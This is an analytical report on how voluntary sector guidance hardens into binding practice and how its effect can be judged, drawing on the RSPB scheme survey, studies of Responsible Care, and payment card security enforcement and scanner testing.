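# The track record of voluntary sector bodies in shaping technology risk practice

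## What sector guidance is and how its effect can be judged

A voluntary sector body is a trade association, an industry consortium or an industry-funded non-profit that firms join by choice and that has no legal power over them. Many such bodies publish technical recommendations, for example on how a bank should test its defences against intruders or how an AI developer should evaluate a model before release. These recommendations are sector guidance if they are not legally binding when published. Firms ignore some of this guidance, while other guidance becomes a condition of staying in business. Some guidance may also lead a government to decide that it need not legislate.

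### Who writes the guidance, and why firms pay for it

US tax law treats a trade association as a business league, which the IRS defines as an association of persons with a common business interest. It may not be run for profit, and its work must improve conditions for a whole line of business. It may lobby to serve that purpose, so the body that writes an industry's guidance may also argue the industry's case to legislators, with the same members paying for both. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about 100 sources for the UK government, notes that trade associations have historically served their members, so they do not easily act as an authority over them.

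Firms pay for sector bodies partly because shared expertise costs less. Small firms in particular often want to meet a standard but lack the staff to work out how. Reputation matters too, especially where one firm's failure damages all the others. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members reviewed each other's safety records in private. British egg producers adopted vaccination, independent audits and a quality mark, the British Lion, after public alarm over salmonella in 1998 reduced consumption. The scheme covered about 85 per cent of British eggs when McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed it.

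The prospect of public rules is another motive for self-regulation. Governments have often built on private systems, as when US securities regulation grew out of the rules of the stock exchanges. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argues that this gives industries a reason to regulate themselves early, so that they can shape public rules they expect anyway. Other industries hope to avoid public rules altogether. In this report, "pre-emption" means heading off a stricter public rule with a voluntary measure. American lawyers use nearly the same word for the displacement of state law by federal law, which this report always calls "federal preemption".

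### Sector guidance, law and formal standards

The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* defines a technical regulation as a document that firms must comply with, and a standard as a document from a recognised body that they may choose to follow. Sector guidance is voluntary in this sense, as is much of what regulators publish. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, makes the same distinction. Its regulations have the force of law, but the OCC (2021) takes no enforcement action and issues no supervisory criticism when a bank departs from supervisory guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) adopts the same position but lets examiners cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Two public-interest groups opposed the rule in the consultation, one of them because it would signal to banks that they had more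 room to ignore guidance. That objection makes sense only if supervisors' non-binding guidance already influences banks, and a bank that expects examiners to return has good reason to follow it. Guidance from a trade association lacks this backing because the association has no examiners.

Formal international standards are also voluntary, but they go through a more demanding procedure. The White House budget office (OMB, 2016) lists five attributes of a body that makes "voluntary consensus standards": openness to interested parties, a balance in which no single interest dominates, due process, an appeals procedure, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Under the WTO agreement, an international body must also open its membership to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. An association that admits only companies from one industry will struggle to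 show that no single interest dominates.

The procedure has legal consequences. US federal agencies must use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. They may consider a consortium's document, but it has no such priority. Antitrust law draws a similar distinction. Competitors who agree on common rules risk a charge of collusion, and a US statute protects standards developers from "per se" liability, under which conduct is condemned without examining its actual effect on competition. AMTSO, an industry group for anti-malware testing, invoked that protection when the company NSS sued it. In June 2019, the Justice Department intervened against dismissal of NSS's claim because there was a factual dispute over whether AMTSO met the statute's definition, which names the same five attributes (Competition Policy International, 2019).

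### How guidance hardens

Hardening is the process by which guidance gains binding force. It can happen by six routes:

- A buyer or a network writes the guidance into its contracts, so that a firm departing from it loses business or pays a penalty.
- A supervisor lets firms know that it will take the guidance into account when it judges their conduct.
- A regulator formally recognises the document as one way of showing that a firm or product meets a legal requirement.
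- A public insurer or other large payer reduces what it pays to firms that do not follow the guidance.
- A legislature, or an agency with power to make rules, copies the guidance into law or refers to it by name.
- Judges and juries treat the guidance as a measure of reasonable care when someone sues over an injury.

Contracts are strongest when imposed by a gatekeeper, a party that can shut a firm out of a market, such as a card network, a browser maker or a device regulator. A gatekeeper's backing can turn guidance into a de facto standard, which firms cannot ignore in practice even though it appears in no law. Clark and Hadfield describe how this happened in the clothing trade. After a factory fire in 2012 and a building collapse in 2013 in Bangladesh, American retailers including Gap agreed on workplace safety standards, put them into their supply contracts and set up inspections. European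 retailers such as H&M went further and accepted binding arbitration.

Supervisors can give voluntary guidance some regulatory force without making it mandatory. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, "confirms" some guidance written by trade bodies. Firms need not follow confirmed guidance, and the FCA does not presume that a firm working differently has broken a rule. But it will not act against conduct that it considers in line with confirmed guidance current at the time, and once it has established a breach, it may use the guidance to judge how serious the breach was. The FCA's *Confirmation criteria* require the text to be free to read and to offer one way of complying, not the only way. A text claiming to be definitive would come closer to a safe harbour, and the FCA wants only a "sturdy breakwater". The FCA lists nine pieces of confirmed guidance, of which eight are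 past their expiry dates, four of them since 2011 or earlier. Trade bodies seem to have made little use of confirmation lately.

British guidance against money laundering has moved even closer to being binding. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), a group of financial trade associations, publishes it and concedes that a private body's guidance cannot bind anyone. But once a Treasury minister has approved the guidance, the Proceeds of Crime Act requires a court to take account of it when deciding whether someone in a regulated firm committed the offence of failing to report suspected laundering. Firms should also record their reasons for departing from good practice, and may have to justify them to the FCA.

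The most direct legal route is incorporation by reference. California requires car air conditioning repairers to own equipment that meets a named standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers, a membership body. The EU designed its AI Act to rely on outside texts from the start. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Act depends on technical standards and codes of practice to turn general requirements into concrete obligations, and describes a standards committee whose members come largely from industry. Companies can thus influence the content of legal duties without the standards or codes first having been purely voluntary.

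Courts give private codes a weaker status. One US ruling, quoted in *Standard of Care Evidence in Playground Safety Guidelines*, treats violation of a private safety code as evidence of negligence but not conclusive proof. New Mexico's model jury instruction, *Ordinary care; evidence*, similarly treats a defendant's compliance with industry standards as evidence of ordinary care but not conclusive proof. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), US courts judging cybersecurity turn to the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and rarely to ISO 27001, even though it is the formal international standard. This is apparently because courts and plaintiffs prefer free documents, especially from a government body. If so, a trade association that sells its guidance or keeps it for members makes courts less likely to rely on it.

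### Uptake, implementation and outcome

Whether sector guidance becomes binding is a separate question from whether it reduces harm. Three measures help in judging its effect. Uptake is the share of firms that say they follow the guidance. Implementation is the share of firms found on checking to have the recommended controls in place. Outcome is the change in harm, such as breaches, errors or overdoses, that the guidance caused.

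A hypothetical association of 200 online retailers recommends encrypting customer records and requiring a second login step for staff. In its annual survey, 160 members say they follow the guidance, so uptake is 80 per cent. An auditor visits all 200 and finds both controls working at 90, which puts implementation at 45 per cent. Members had 50 breaches in the year before the guidance and 46 in the year after. The outcome is an 8 per cent fall in breaches, provided that the guidance caused all of it.

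The 70 firms that account for the gap between the survey and the audit need not have lied. Some may have encrypted most of their records, or bought a login system and switched it on for only half the staff. Many breaches may also have begun at a supplier, where neither control helps. A single scheme can affect some harms more than others. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a study of a voluntary environmental programme in which adoption was associated with some reduction in air pollution but no significant reduction in water pollution. One hypothesis in the study is that firms get less credit for reducing water pollution because it is less visible.

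### Why the effect is hard to prove

Firms that join a scheme already differ from firms that stay out. Suppose that another 200 retailers never joined the invented association, and that their breaches fell from 80 to 74 a year over the same period. Members had about 38 per cent fewer breaches than outsiders both before and after the guidance, so that gap cannot be credited to the guidance. Members' breaches fell by 8 per cent and outsiders' by 7.5 per cent, so the guidance may have contributed almost nothing, and members may have had fewer breaches because careful firms were the ones that joined.

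The bias can also run the other way. Poor performers may join a voluntary scheme for the good name it gives them, which is called adverse selection. Members then look worse than outsiders even if the guidance helps them. Outsiders are also an imperfect comparison group because they can often read the same guidance. The FCA requires confirmed guidance to be free to all, and JMLSG encourages financial firms outside its membership to have regard to its guidance as good practice. If the 200 outside retailers improved because they copied the members, the comparison understates the guidance's effect. Researchers can reduce these problems by following the same firms over time and by finding a reason for joining that is unrelated to performance, but many schemes offer no such reason.

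Much of the evidence comes from the firms themselves. McEntaggart and colleagues warn that surveys and interviews collect stated motives, which may not match behaviour, and they found only one study with an experimental design. Independent checks help, but the same review reports that monitors tend to be more lenient when the firm pays them directly, when they face more competition, and when they have a long-standing relationship with the firm. Implementation figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who did the checking and who paid for it.

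Other influences arrive at the same time as the guidance, so it is easy to credit the wrong cause. A serious breach may prompt an industry to write recommendations, insurers to raise premiums and regulators to inspect more often, all within a year. The US Toxics Release Inventory, a compulsory public register of chemical releases, was followed by a fall in pollution. One of the most detailed studies, as McEntaggart and colleagues summarise it, found little public interest in the register and attributed much of the improvement to ordinary regulation, monitoring and enforcement, whereas many observers credited publicity.

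Pre-emption is harder still to document, because a rule that was never made leaves little trace and officials seldom have to explain the rules they quietly drop. Even when they withdraw a plan publicly and cite the industry's guidance, the real reason may be a lack of money or votes. Economists have modelled the bargain between industry and regulator, and the automated-trading case below discusses that model. Failed pre-emption is much easier to see. When UK pub companies faced complaints about their treatment of tenants, the government told them to regulate themselves by a set deadline. They missed it, and the government eventually brought in the Pubs Code Regulations 2016. Had the companies met the deadline, there would be a voluntary code and no statute, and nobody could say with confidence that a statute would otherwise have followed.

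### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every case below.

1. Who wrote the guidance? Studies of food and alcohol marketing in several countries found that industry-defined standards tend to be weak. Leniency may still pay off if it draws in many firms, each of which improves a little.
2. What did it ask firms to do? An auditor can check for a specific control, such as encryption, far more easily than for a general principle.
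3. What made firms comply? The answer may be a gatekeeper, a customer, a supervisor or nothing beyond goodwill. For the voluntary commitments of AI developers, *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies reputation, contract and bilateral pressure.
4. What did anyone measure? A figure may describe uptake, implementation or outcome, and industry publicity can easily pass off the first as the last.
5. What happened to the law? Legislators may have adopted the guidance, replaced it with something stricter, or left the field alone.

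Small differences in the answer to the third question can matter a lot. Germany rewarded companies that joined the EU's voluntary environmental audit scheme with lighter regulation, while most other countries did not. By 2000 the scheme had enrolled 6.5 per cent of potential participants in Germany and 0.25 per cent in the UK. Within Germany, Bavaria gave more relief than North Rhine-Westphalia and enrolled 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in North Rhine-Westphalia. These figures do not measure whether companies polluted less.

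The cases here were chosen because they are well documented, which biases them towards guidance that became compulsory or failed in public. Lawyers, officials and researchers write about that guidance, but hardly anyone writes about a document that members downloaded once and forgot. There are many such documents. For AI alone, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 standards and a study that identified more than 600 soft-law programmes (non-binding instruments such as principles, codes and certification schemes). A handful of well-recorded cases can show how guidance takes hold and what stops it, but measuring how often it takes hold requires studies that follow many firms or programmes at once.

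## How often voluntary programmes work: the studies that count

Some studies of voluntary programmes score many schemes individually, while others compare one programme's members with firms that stayed out. Most of this work concerns pollution and energy use. Governments have promoted voluntary environmental schemes since the 1980s, and researchers can get yearly figures from the US Toxics Release Inventory instead of relying on a scheme's organisers.

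### A bird charity's count of 161 schemes

The largest count of voluntary schemes is in *Using regulation as a last resort*, a 2015 report by McCarthy and Morling for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. They searched the web for schemes in any industry and found enough information to assess 161. About two-thirds dealt with the environment, and the rest with matters such as advertising, labelling, and health and safety.

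Each scheme could score 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of target achievement, the ambition of its targets, and uptake. It scored 0 for achievement if it met half its targets or fewer, and 1 if it met more than three-quarters. The same cut-offs applied to uptake. A scheme scored 0 for ambition if its targets were too weak to meet the public goal or if firms would have reached them anyway.

On this scoring, 82 per cent of schemes scored 0 on at least one measure. Ambition was the most common weakness, with 78 per cent of the schemes assessed for it scoring 0, compared with 64 per cent for achievement and 57 per cent for uptake. One bad score matters because a scheme's effect is its ambition, uptake and achievement multiplied together. The RSPB gives the example of a scheme that asks firms to cut emissions by 20 per cent. If half the industry joins and four-fifths of those firms meet the target, the industry's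 emissions fall by only 8 per cent.

Ninety per cent of schemes run by industry alone had at least one low score, against 78 per cent of those with some government involvement, although a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.09). Outside pressure made a clearer difference. Of the schemes backed by related regulation, tax incentives or a credible threat of regulation, 66 per cent had at least one low score, against 92 per cent of the others. That comparison is rough, because the others include schemes for which the RSPB had no information about outside pressure.

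The RSPB campaigns for environmental law. Its review tested the UK government's principle that regulation should be a last resort, and concluded that the principle is hard to justify. Some of its scoring choices favour that conclusion, such as treating a scheme that meets half its targets as no better than one that meets none. But the RSPB also favoured the schemes by accepting industry's own reports without checking their quality and by giving schemes credit for any target met, whatever the cause. It could judge only 16 per cent of schemes on all three counts, so most had fewer chances to fail than the method allowed. The 82 per cent is therefore more likely too low than too high, at least by the RSPB's own standard of success.

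### Small gains, few members

A firm can meet a programme's target even if the programme did not cause the improvement. *Reality Check*, a book of case studies edited by Morgenstern and Pizer, tries to estimate what firms would have done without each programme. Their summary in the magazine *Resources* covers programmes in the US, Europe and Japan.

| Programme | What encouraged firms to take part | Estimated effect |
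|---|---|---|
| 33/50, US (toxic releases) | Public recognition, fear of regulation | Up to 28 per cent, disputed |
| Energy agreements, Denmark | Near-total rebate of a green tax, repayable on default | 2 to 8 per cent |
| Climate Change Agreements, UK | Part of a package with an energy tax | Modest |
| Keidanren action plan, Japan | Threat of a tax or emissions cap | On target, but an economic slowdown may explain part of it |
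| Climate Wise, US | Free technical advice | Little or none, and gone after two years |
| Cement industry pledge, Germany | Nothing at first | No faster than the trend of the previous two decades |

All the energy and climate programmes had effects below 10 per cent, typically about 5 per cent. Stronger incentives greatly increased participation but did little to improve each participant's results. The UK agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible.

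The largest estimate in the table is also the least reliable. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme to persuade firms to halve their releases of 17 chemicals, and one study credited it with a 28 per cent reduction in its first three years. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) compares that study with later ones. One concluded that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began and joined to claim credit for them. Another found that the gains in the chemical industry disappeared once it excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals, which firms had to phase out under an international treaty. The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals anyway.

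Coglianese and Nash treat a programme's total effect as the number of participants multiplied by the average effect on each. Most programmes attract few participants. The EPA's flagship scheme, Performance Track, peaked at about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Programmes with larger rewards tend to set stricter entry conditions, which reduces the number of firms that join. Strict conditions did not guarantee good environmental performance either. The EPA's inspector general found that some Performance Track "leaders" had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes are at best a modest supplement to regulation. They also worry that such programmes relieve politicians of the pressure to regulate, a possibility researchers have since tested in opinion experiments (discussed below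 with automated trading).

However, governments designed most of these programmes, and they can offer members tax rebates or fewer inspections, which trade associations cannot. Responsible Care is the most closely studied case of guidance that an industry writes for itself.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Nash, in a chapter on trade association codes, observes that associations impose environmental codes on their members mainly in industries the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy.

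The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Every year each firm assessed itself and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

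To find out whether this worked, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, which gave them 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry:

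relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than its size and products would suggest. King and Lenox averaged the scores for each firm and asked how quickly they improved:

improvement = β·x + δ·(member) + error

Here x stands for the firm's other characteristics, such as its size and how well known it was, and δ is the difference that membership made. If the programme worked, δ should be positive. It was negative, so members improved more slowly than comparable outsiders. When King and Lenox ran a stricter version that compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this version had little data from which to estimate δ. The safest reading is that they found no benefit and some signs of harm.

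Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same decade. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members carried on at their old pace. A study of members alone would have shown steady progress, which might have been credited to the code. King and Lenox suggest one explanation more favourable to the programme, which is that it drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the firms that had not joined.

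### Adverse selection and free riding

King and Lenox also looked at which firms joined. Large, well-known firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to belong, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect, but so were firms that polluted more than others in their own branch. This looks like adverse selection. Poor performers gain most from a membership that makes all members look alike, and belonging takes little effort when nobody checks what members do. After an accident, a firm can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

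The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. All members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, so the first participants were largely firms that already belonged for other reasons. If dirty firms were joining for cover, the firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 should have been dirtier than existing members, and clean firms should have been leaving. King and Lenox found little sign of either. The association's members may have been dirtier to begin with. The data do show that the code failed to screen out poor performers or make them catch up.

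Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for, in this case the chemical industry's reputation. A firm could do this in two ways. It could stay outside the programme, save the cost and still gain if the public came to trust chemical companies more. Or it could join, sign the annual form and change very little, which economists call moral hazard. Some firms contribute anyway. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that the effort can be worthwhile even if others contribute nothing.

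Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox had not fully dealt with differences between members and non-members. An early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* therefore used the circumstances of a firm's other plants as a reason for joining that was unrelated to a particular plant's pollution. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow more willing to join, but it would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The draft found no reduction at members' plants on average, and in several versions of the analysis their air pollution per employee, weighted for toxicity, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar non-member plants. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, put the rise in members' total toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent. The size of the estimated harm depends on the method, but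 neither version found a benefit.

These studies measure routine releases, but the code was a response to the Bhopal accident. King and Lenox left accidents out because these are too rare to reveal much about any one firm. A programme could fail to reduce routine releases and still make another such accident less likely.

### What changed with certification

According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond what regulations required in the late 1980s, but only 25 per cent did by 2002, as the law caught up with the programme. Outsiders gave the programme little recognition, and some called for independent oversight. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's vice-president responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added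 a security programme with third-party verification. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), members argued intensely over whether to accept outside certification, but it became mandatory in 2005.

King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, after some initial resistance, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining firms that fell short. He cites his later research with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. This is encouraging, but King is not a neutral judge of the reform's success, because he credits his own earlier work with helping to bring it about.

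The American Chemistry Council's current figures are not enough to show whether Responsible Care works. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The audits mean that outsiders now check the work, which nobody did in the 1990s. But the 6 per cent cut, like earlier figures, is not compared with what non-members did over the same years. Vidovic and colleagues noted in 2013 that the American debate still rested on data from the 1990s and on programmes that had ended or changed substantially. Findings about the early Responsible Care are therefore a poor guide to how well the certified version works.

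### When a commitment is more than symbolic

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a regulator. The institute has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies faced no equivalent threat. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish each other, so an association may need an outsider to punish its members.

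Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves then improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, and those with a poor compliance record were the least likely to keep it.

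This seems to contradict the RSPB's finding that schemes did better under threat, but the two studies looked at different kinds of threat. The RSPB counted a threat to regulate a whole industry if its scheme failed, which gives every firm a reason to want the scheme to succeed. In Short and Toffel's study, the explicit threat was made against a particular facility, which could make the promise just to get out of trouble. Inspections helped in their study because somebody kept checking after the promise was made. Their facilities were also promising to obey existing law, whereas sector guidance often asks for more than the law does.

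### From pollution to technology risk

The incentives behind these results apply fairly directly to technology. A software company can sign a security code for the sake of its reputation as easily as a chemical company can sign an environmental one, and customers find it just as hard to see whether anything has changed. Like much technology guidance, Responsible Care also recommended practices and left the results to each firm.

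The numbers apply less well to technology risk. Cutting energy use saves money, so firms already have some reason to do it and a programme has less to add, whereas a firm that neglects security may leave its customers to bear much of the loss. Measurement is a bigger obstacle. King and Lenox remark that their study would have been almost impossible in many industries, because chemical emissions are among the best-measured harms in the US economy. Breaches and AI failures have no comparable register, and like chemical accidents they can be too rare at any one firm to show a trend. Another reason for caution is that the RSPB's non-environmental schemes did worse, with 92 per cent scoring low on at least one count, against 77 per cent of the environmental ones.

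Some technology guidance has the backing of a gatekeeper, such as a card network or a browser maker, an advantage most of the environmental programmes lacked. The environmental results are therefore more relevant to technology guidance that has not yet become a requirement.

Most AI guidance is at that stage. Gutierrez and Marchant (2021) compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI, and only about three in ten publicly mentioned any enforcement mechanism. Some of those mechanisms may never be used. Throughout the 1990s, the association behind Responsible Care had the power to expel members but did not use it. The database covers stated enforcement mechanisms, not whether AI developers keep their promises, which a later case examines.

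### The range, and why there is no single figure

The success rate in the RSPB's data depends on how success is defined. Of the schemes it could judge on their targets, 36 per cent met more than half of them. Only 18 per cent had no low score on any measure assessed, and 9 per cent got the top score on every one, though the RSPB had judged none of those on all three measures. Among schemes backed by regulation, tax incentives or a credible threat, 34 per cent had no low score, compared with 8 per cent of the others. A fair estimate is that between one in ten and one in three schemes do reasonably well on their own terms.

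Estimates of the harm avoided are lower and less certain. They range from a 28 per cent reduction in toxic releases, which later studies dispute, to pollution about 16 per cent higher than at comparable plants outside the scheme. Most estimates for energy programmes fall between no reduction and a 10 per cent reduction.

These studies can't be combined into a single success rate, because nobody has a list of all the schemes. By one estimate, Europe alone had more than 300 voluntary environmental programmes in 1996, almost twice as many as the RSPB could assess worldwide two decades later, and schemes that leave a published record are unlikely to be typical. The rate also depends on whether success means joining, meeting a target or reducing harm. Programmes also change while keeping the same name. Responsible Care would have counted as a failure in a 1996 survey, but after 2005 it was a different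 scheme.

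## Payment card security: a private standard enforced by contract

Responsible Care relied on its members' goodwill for its first decade. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) was also created by industry, but card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require every business that stores, processes or transmits card data to follow it. A shop that ignores it can lose the ability to take cards. In a later case, browser makers have similar power over the companies that issue website certificates.

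### One standard for all the card brands

Visa wrote the first version of the standard and released it under its own name in December 2004. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), the other card brands aligned their own security programmes with it, and in 2006 the founding brands announced a new body, the PCI Security Standards Council, to maintain it. The Council's brands include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB. The standard became mandatory in practice almost at once, because the companies that wrote it already controlled access to the card networks.

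The standard has twelve main requirements. Some are technical, such as encrypting card data in transmission and changing the default passwords on new equipment. Others concern the organisation, such as limiting access to staff who need it and keeping a security policy. The version in use from 2019 to 2024 broke these down into 252 detailed requirements and 417 test procedures. Most of the requirements are far easier to check than Responsible Care's codes were.

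The Council now publishes 15 standards. Merchants, banks, processors and technology suppliers can join it and comment on drafts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a 64-member advisory board that may vote on new standards and major revisions before release. But the Council does not enforce its standards against merchants. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* explains that the Council owns the PCI DSS, while Visa enforces it for its own network.

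*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) lists eight specifications from the PCI Security Standards Council. Only the PCI DSS and a specification for companies that make and issue cards were compulsory, and the other six were recommendations. A specification was therefore not binding just because the Council wrote it.

### From card network to bank to shop

Two banks take part in a card payment. The issuing bank gave the customer the card, and the acquiring bank holds the shop's account and collects the money. The card network makes its rules for the banks, and the obligation reaches the shop through the acquiring bank:

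1. The network makes the acquiring bank responsible for its merchants' compliance.
2. The bank tells its merchants what they must do, and requires proof of compliance if they want to keep their accounts.
3. The merchant assesses itself or brings in an assessor, and sends the result to the bank.
4. The bank reports to the network. Mastercard wants a status report on the larger merchants every six months.
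5. If a merchant falls short, the network can charge the bank. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets the maximum for a larger merchant at $25,000 for the first violation in a year, rising to $200,000 for the fourth. Mastercard can also have the merchant cut off, or end the bank's own membership.

Visa works in much the same way. The bank must pay any penalty and may not tell the merchant that Visa imposed it on the merchant. The bank therefore has reason to recover the money through its own contract with the merchant.

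How much proof a merchant must give depends on its size. Mastercard uses four levels:

| Level | Mastercard transactions a year | Annual proof | Must the bank report it to Mastercard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment and report | Yes |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire, in some cases with an assessor | Yes |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, online only | Self-assessment questionnaire | Only on request |
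| 4 | All others | Self-assessment questionnaire | No |

Merchants may also need a scan every three months, in which an approved company checks their systems over the internet for known weaknesses. A scan cannot show how a shop stores card numbers on its own computers or who can enter the server room. An on-site assessor can check both, but most merchants never meet one. Even at Level 1, the assessor may be a certified member of the merchant's own staff. The current table in Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* also allows a company executive to sign the attestation.

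The networks have sometimes relaxed their demands. Mastercard once planned to require every Level 2 merchant to pay for an outside audit by the end of 2010, but it postponed the deadline by six months and made the audit optional, as American Banker reported in *MasterCard Revises Level 2 Merchant PCI Measure*. Visa and Mastercard now excuse merchants from proving compliance if they meet certain conditions, such as taking at least three-quarters of their payments through chip terminals. In February 2025 Mastercard still required these merchants to follow the standard, but by April its *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025) had removed that requirement. Gatekeepers such as the card networks can therefore loosen requirements as well as tighten them, even if the Council leaves the standard unchanged.

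Mastercard is also less strict with banks than with large shops. Issuing and acquiring banks must follow either the PCI DSS or the international standard ISO 27001, but they do not have to prove that they do.

Large merchants responded to the pressure. *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data*, in American Banker, reported older Visa figures showing that all of the roughly 1,252 largest US merchants had confirmed that they did not store prohibited card data. There is little evidence on small merchants. According to *PCI Report Poses a Quandary*, in Digital Transactions, Visa's published statistics gave no compliance rate for the category of smallest merchants, which made up 99 per cent of its US merchants. All these figures measure only uptake of the standard.

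### Six scanners and a shop full of holes

Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested how reliably a certificate showed that a merchant was secure. They built an online shop with OpenCart, a package that real merchants use, and planted 35 security weaknesses in it. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the standard required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. An outside scan could not detect the other six weaknesses, which concerned storage, such as keeping card numbers unencrypted.

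The researchers then ordered scans like any other customer. They approached eight services and tested six, because two would not quote a price. Four of the six were on the Council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with all its weaknesses in place. The researchers fixed only what the service told them to fix, ordered another scan, and continued until the shop passed. No service certified the shop as first built, but all six eventually certified it while it still had serious faults.

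| Service | Price | Approved by the Council | Weaknesses found at first, out of 29 | Weaknesses left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

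Scanner 4, which costs about a sixth as much as Scanner 1, runs on Scanner 1's system, so their results are identical. Scanner 2 was the best by a wide margin, but the merchant was required to fix all seven of the weaknesses it left behind.

The scanners failed in two ways. First, they missed some weaknesses entirely. None of the six detected that the shop sent customers' login details unencrypted, or found either of the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form. The shop's records show that each service sent it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they had apparently looked for such flaws. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better, which suggests that part of the problem is technical.

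The scanning services also let pass some weaknesses that they had found, which is harder to excuse than missing them. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure under the Council's scanning guidelines, but only two insisted on a fix. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that five of the six services broke the guidelines by ignoring problems they had detected. One reason they suggest is that a lenient scanner may keep more customers than a strict one. McEntaggart and colleagues' review found the same tendency toward leniency among monitors paid by the firms they inspect.

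The researchers tested a small sample of six services, chosen partly for apparent quality and partly for price, and could not test on-site audits. Their findings therefore apply most directly to smaller online merchants, who depend on scans and questionnaires. The questionnaires offer little protection against a careless or dishonest merchant. In the longest version, 271 of the 340 questions concern company policy or software functions that no outsider can check automatically, and a scanner could verify only 31 of the rest.

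The researchers sent their paper to the Council in May 2019. An experienced member replied that the Council had passed it to the companies that run its tests for scanning services. The member said the Council regularly warns or removes poor scanners after customer complaints, and keeps changing its tests so that scanners cannot learn to game them. The member also said that banks and card networks needed faster, automated ways to inspect compliance reports.

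### The 1,203 real shops

If scanners pass faulty shops, real shops should have faults too. Rahaman and colleagues wrote a tool that could make 17 of the 29 checks without disturbing a live site, and ran it on 1,203 websites that took card payments. They chose 810 from ten categories of popular sites and 393 from the top and bottom of a list of the million most visited. They found that 94 per cent had at least one weakness, 86 per cent had at least one that should have made them fail, and 43 per cent had two or more such weaknesses. Of the sites from the bottom of the list, 95 per cent failed, compared with 82 per cent of those from the top.

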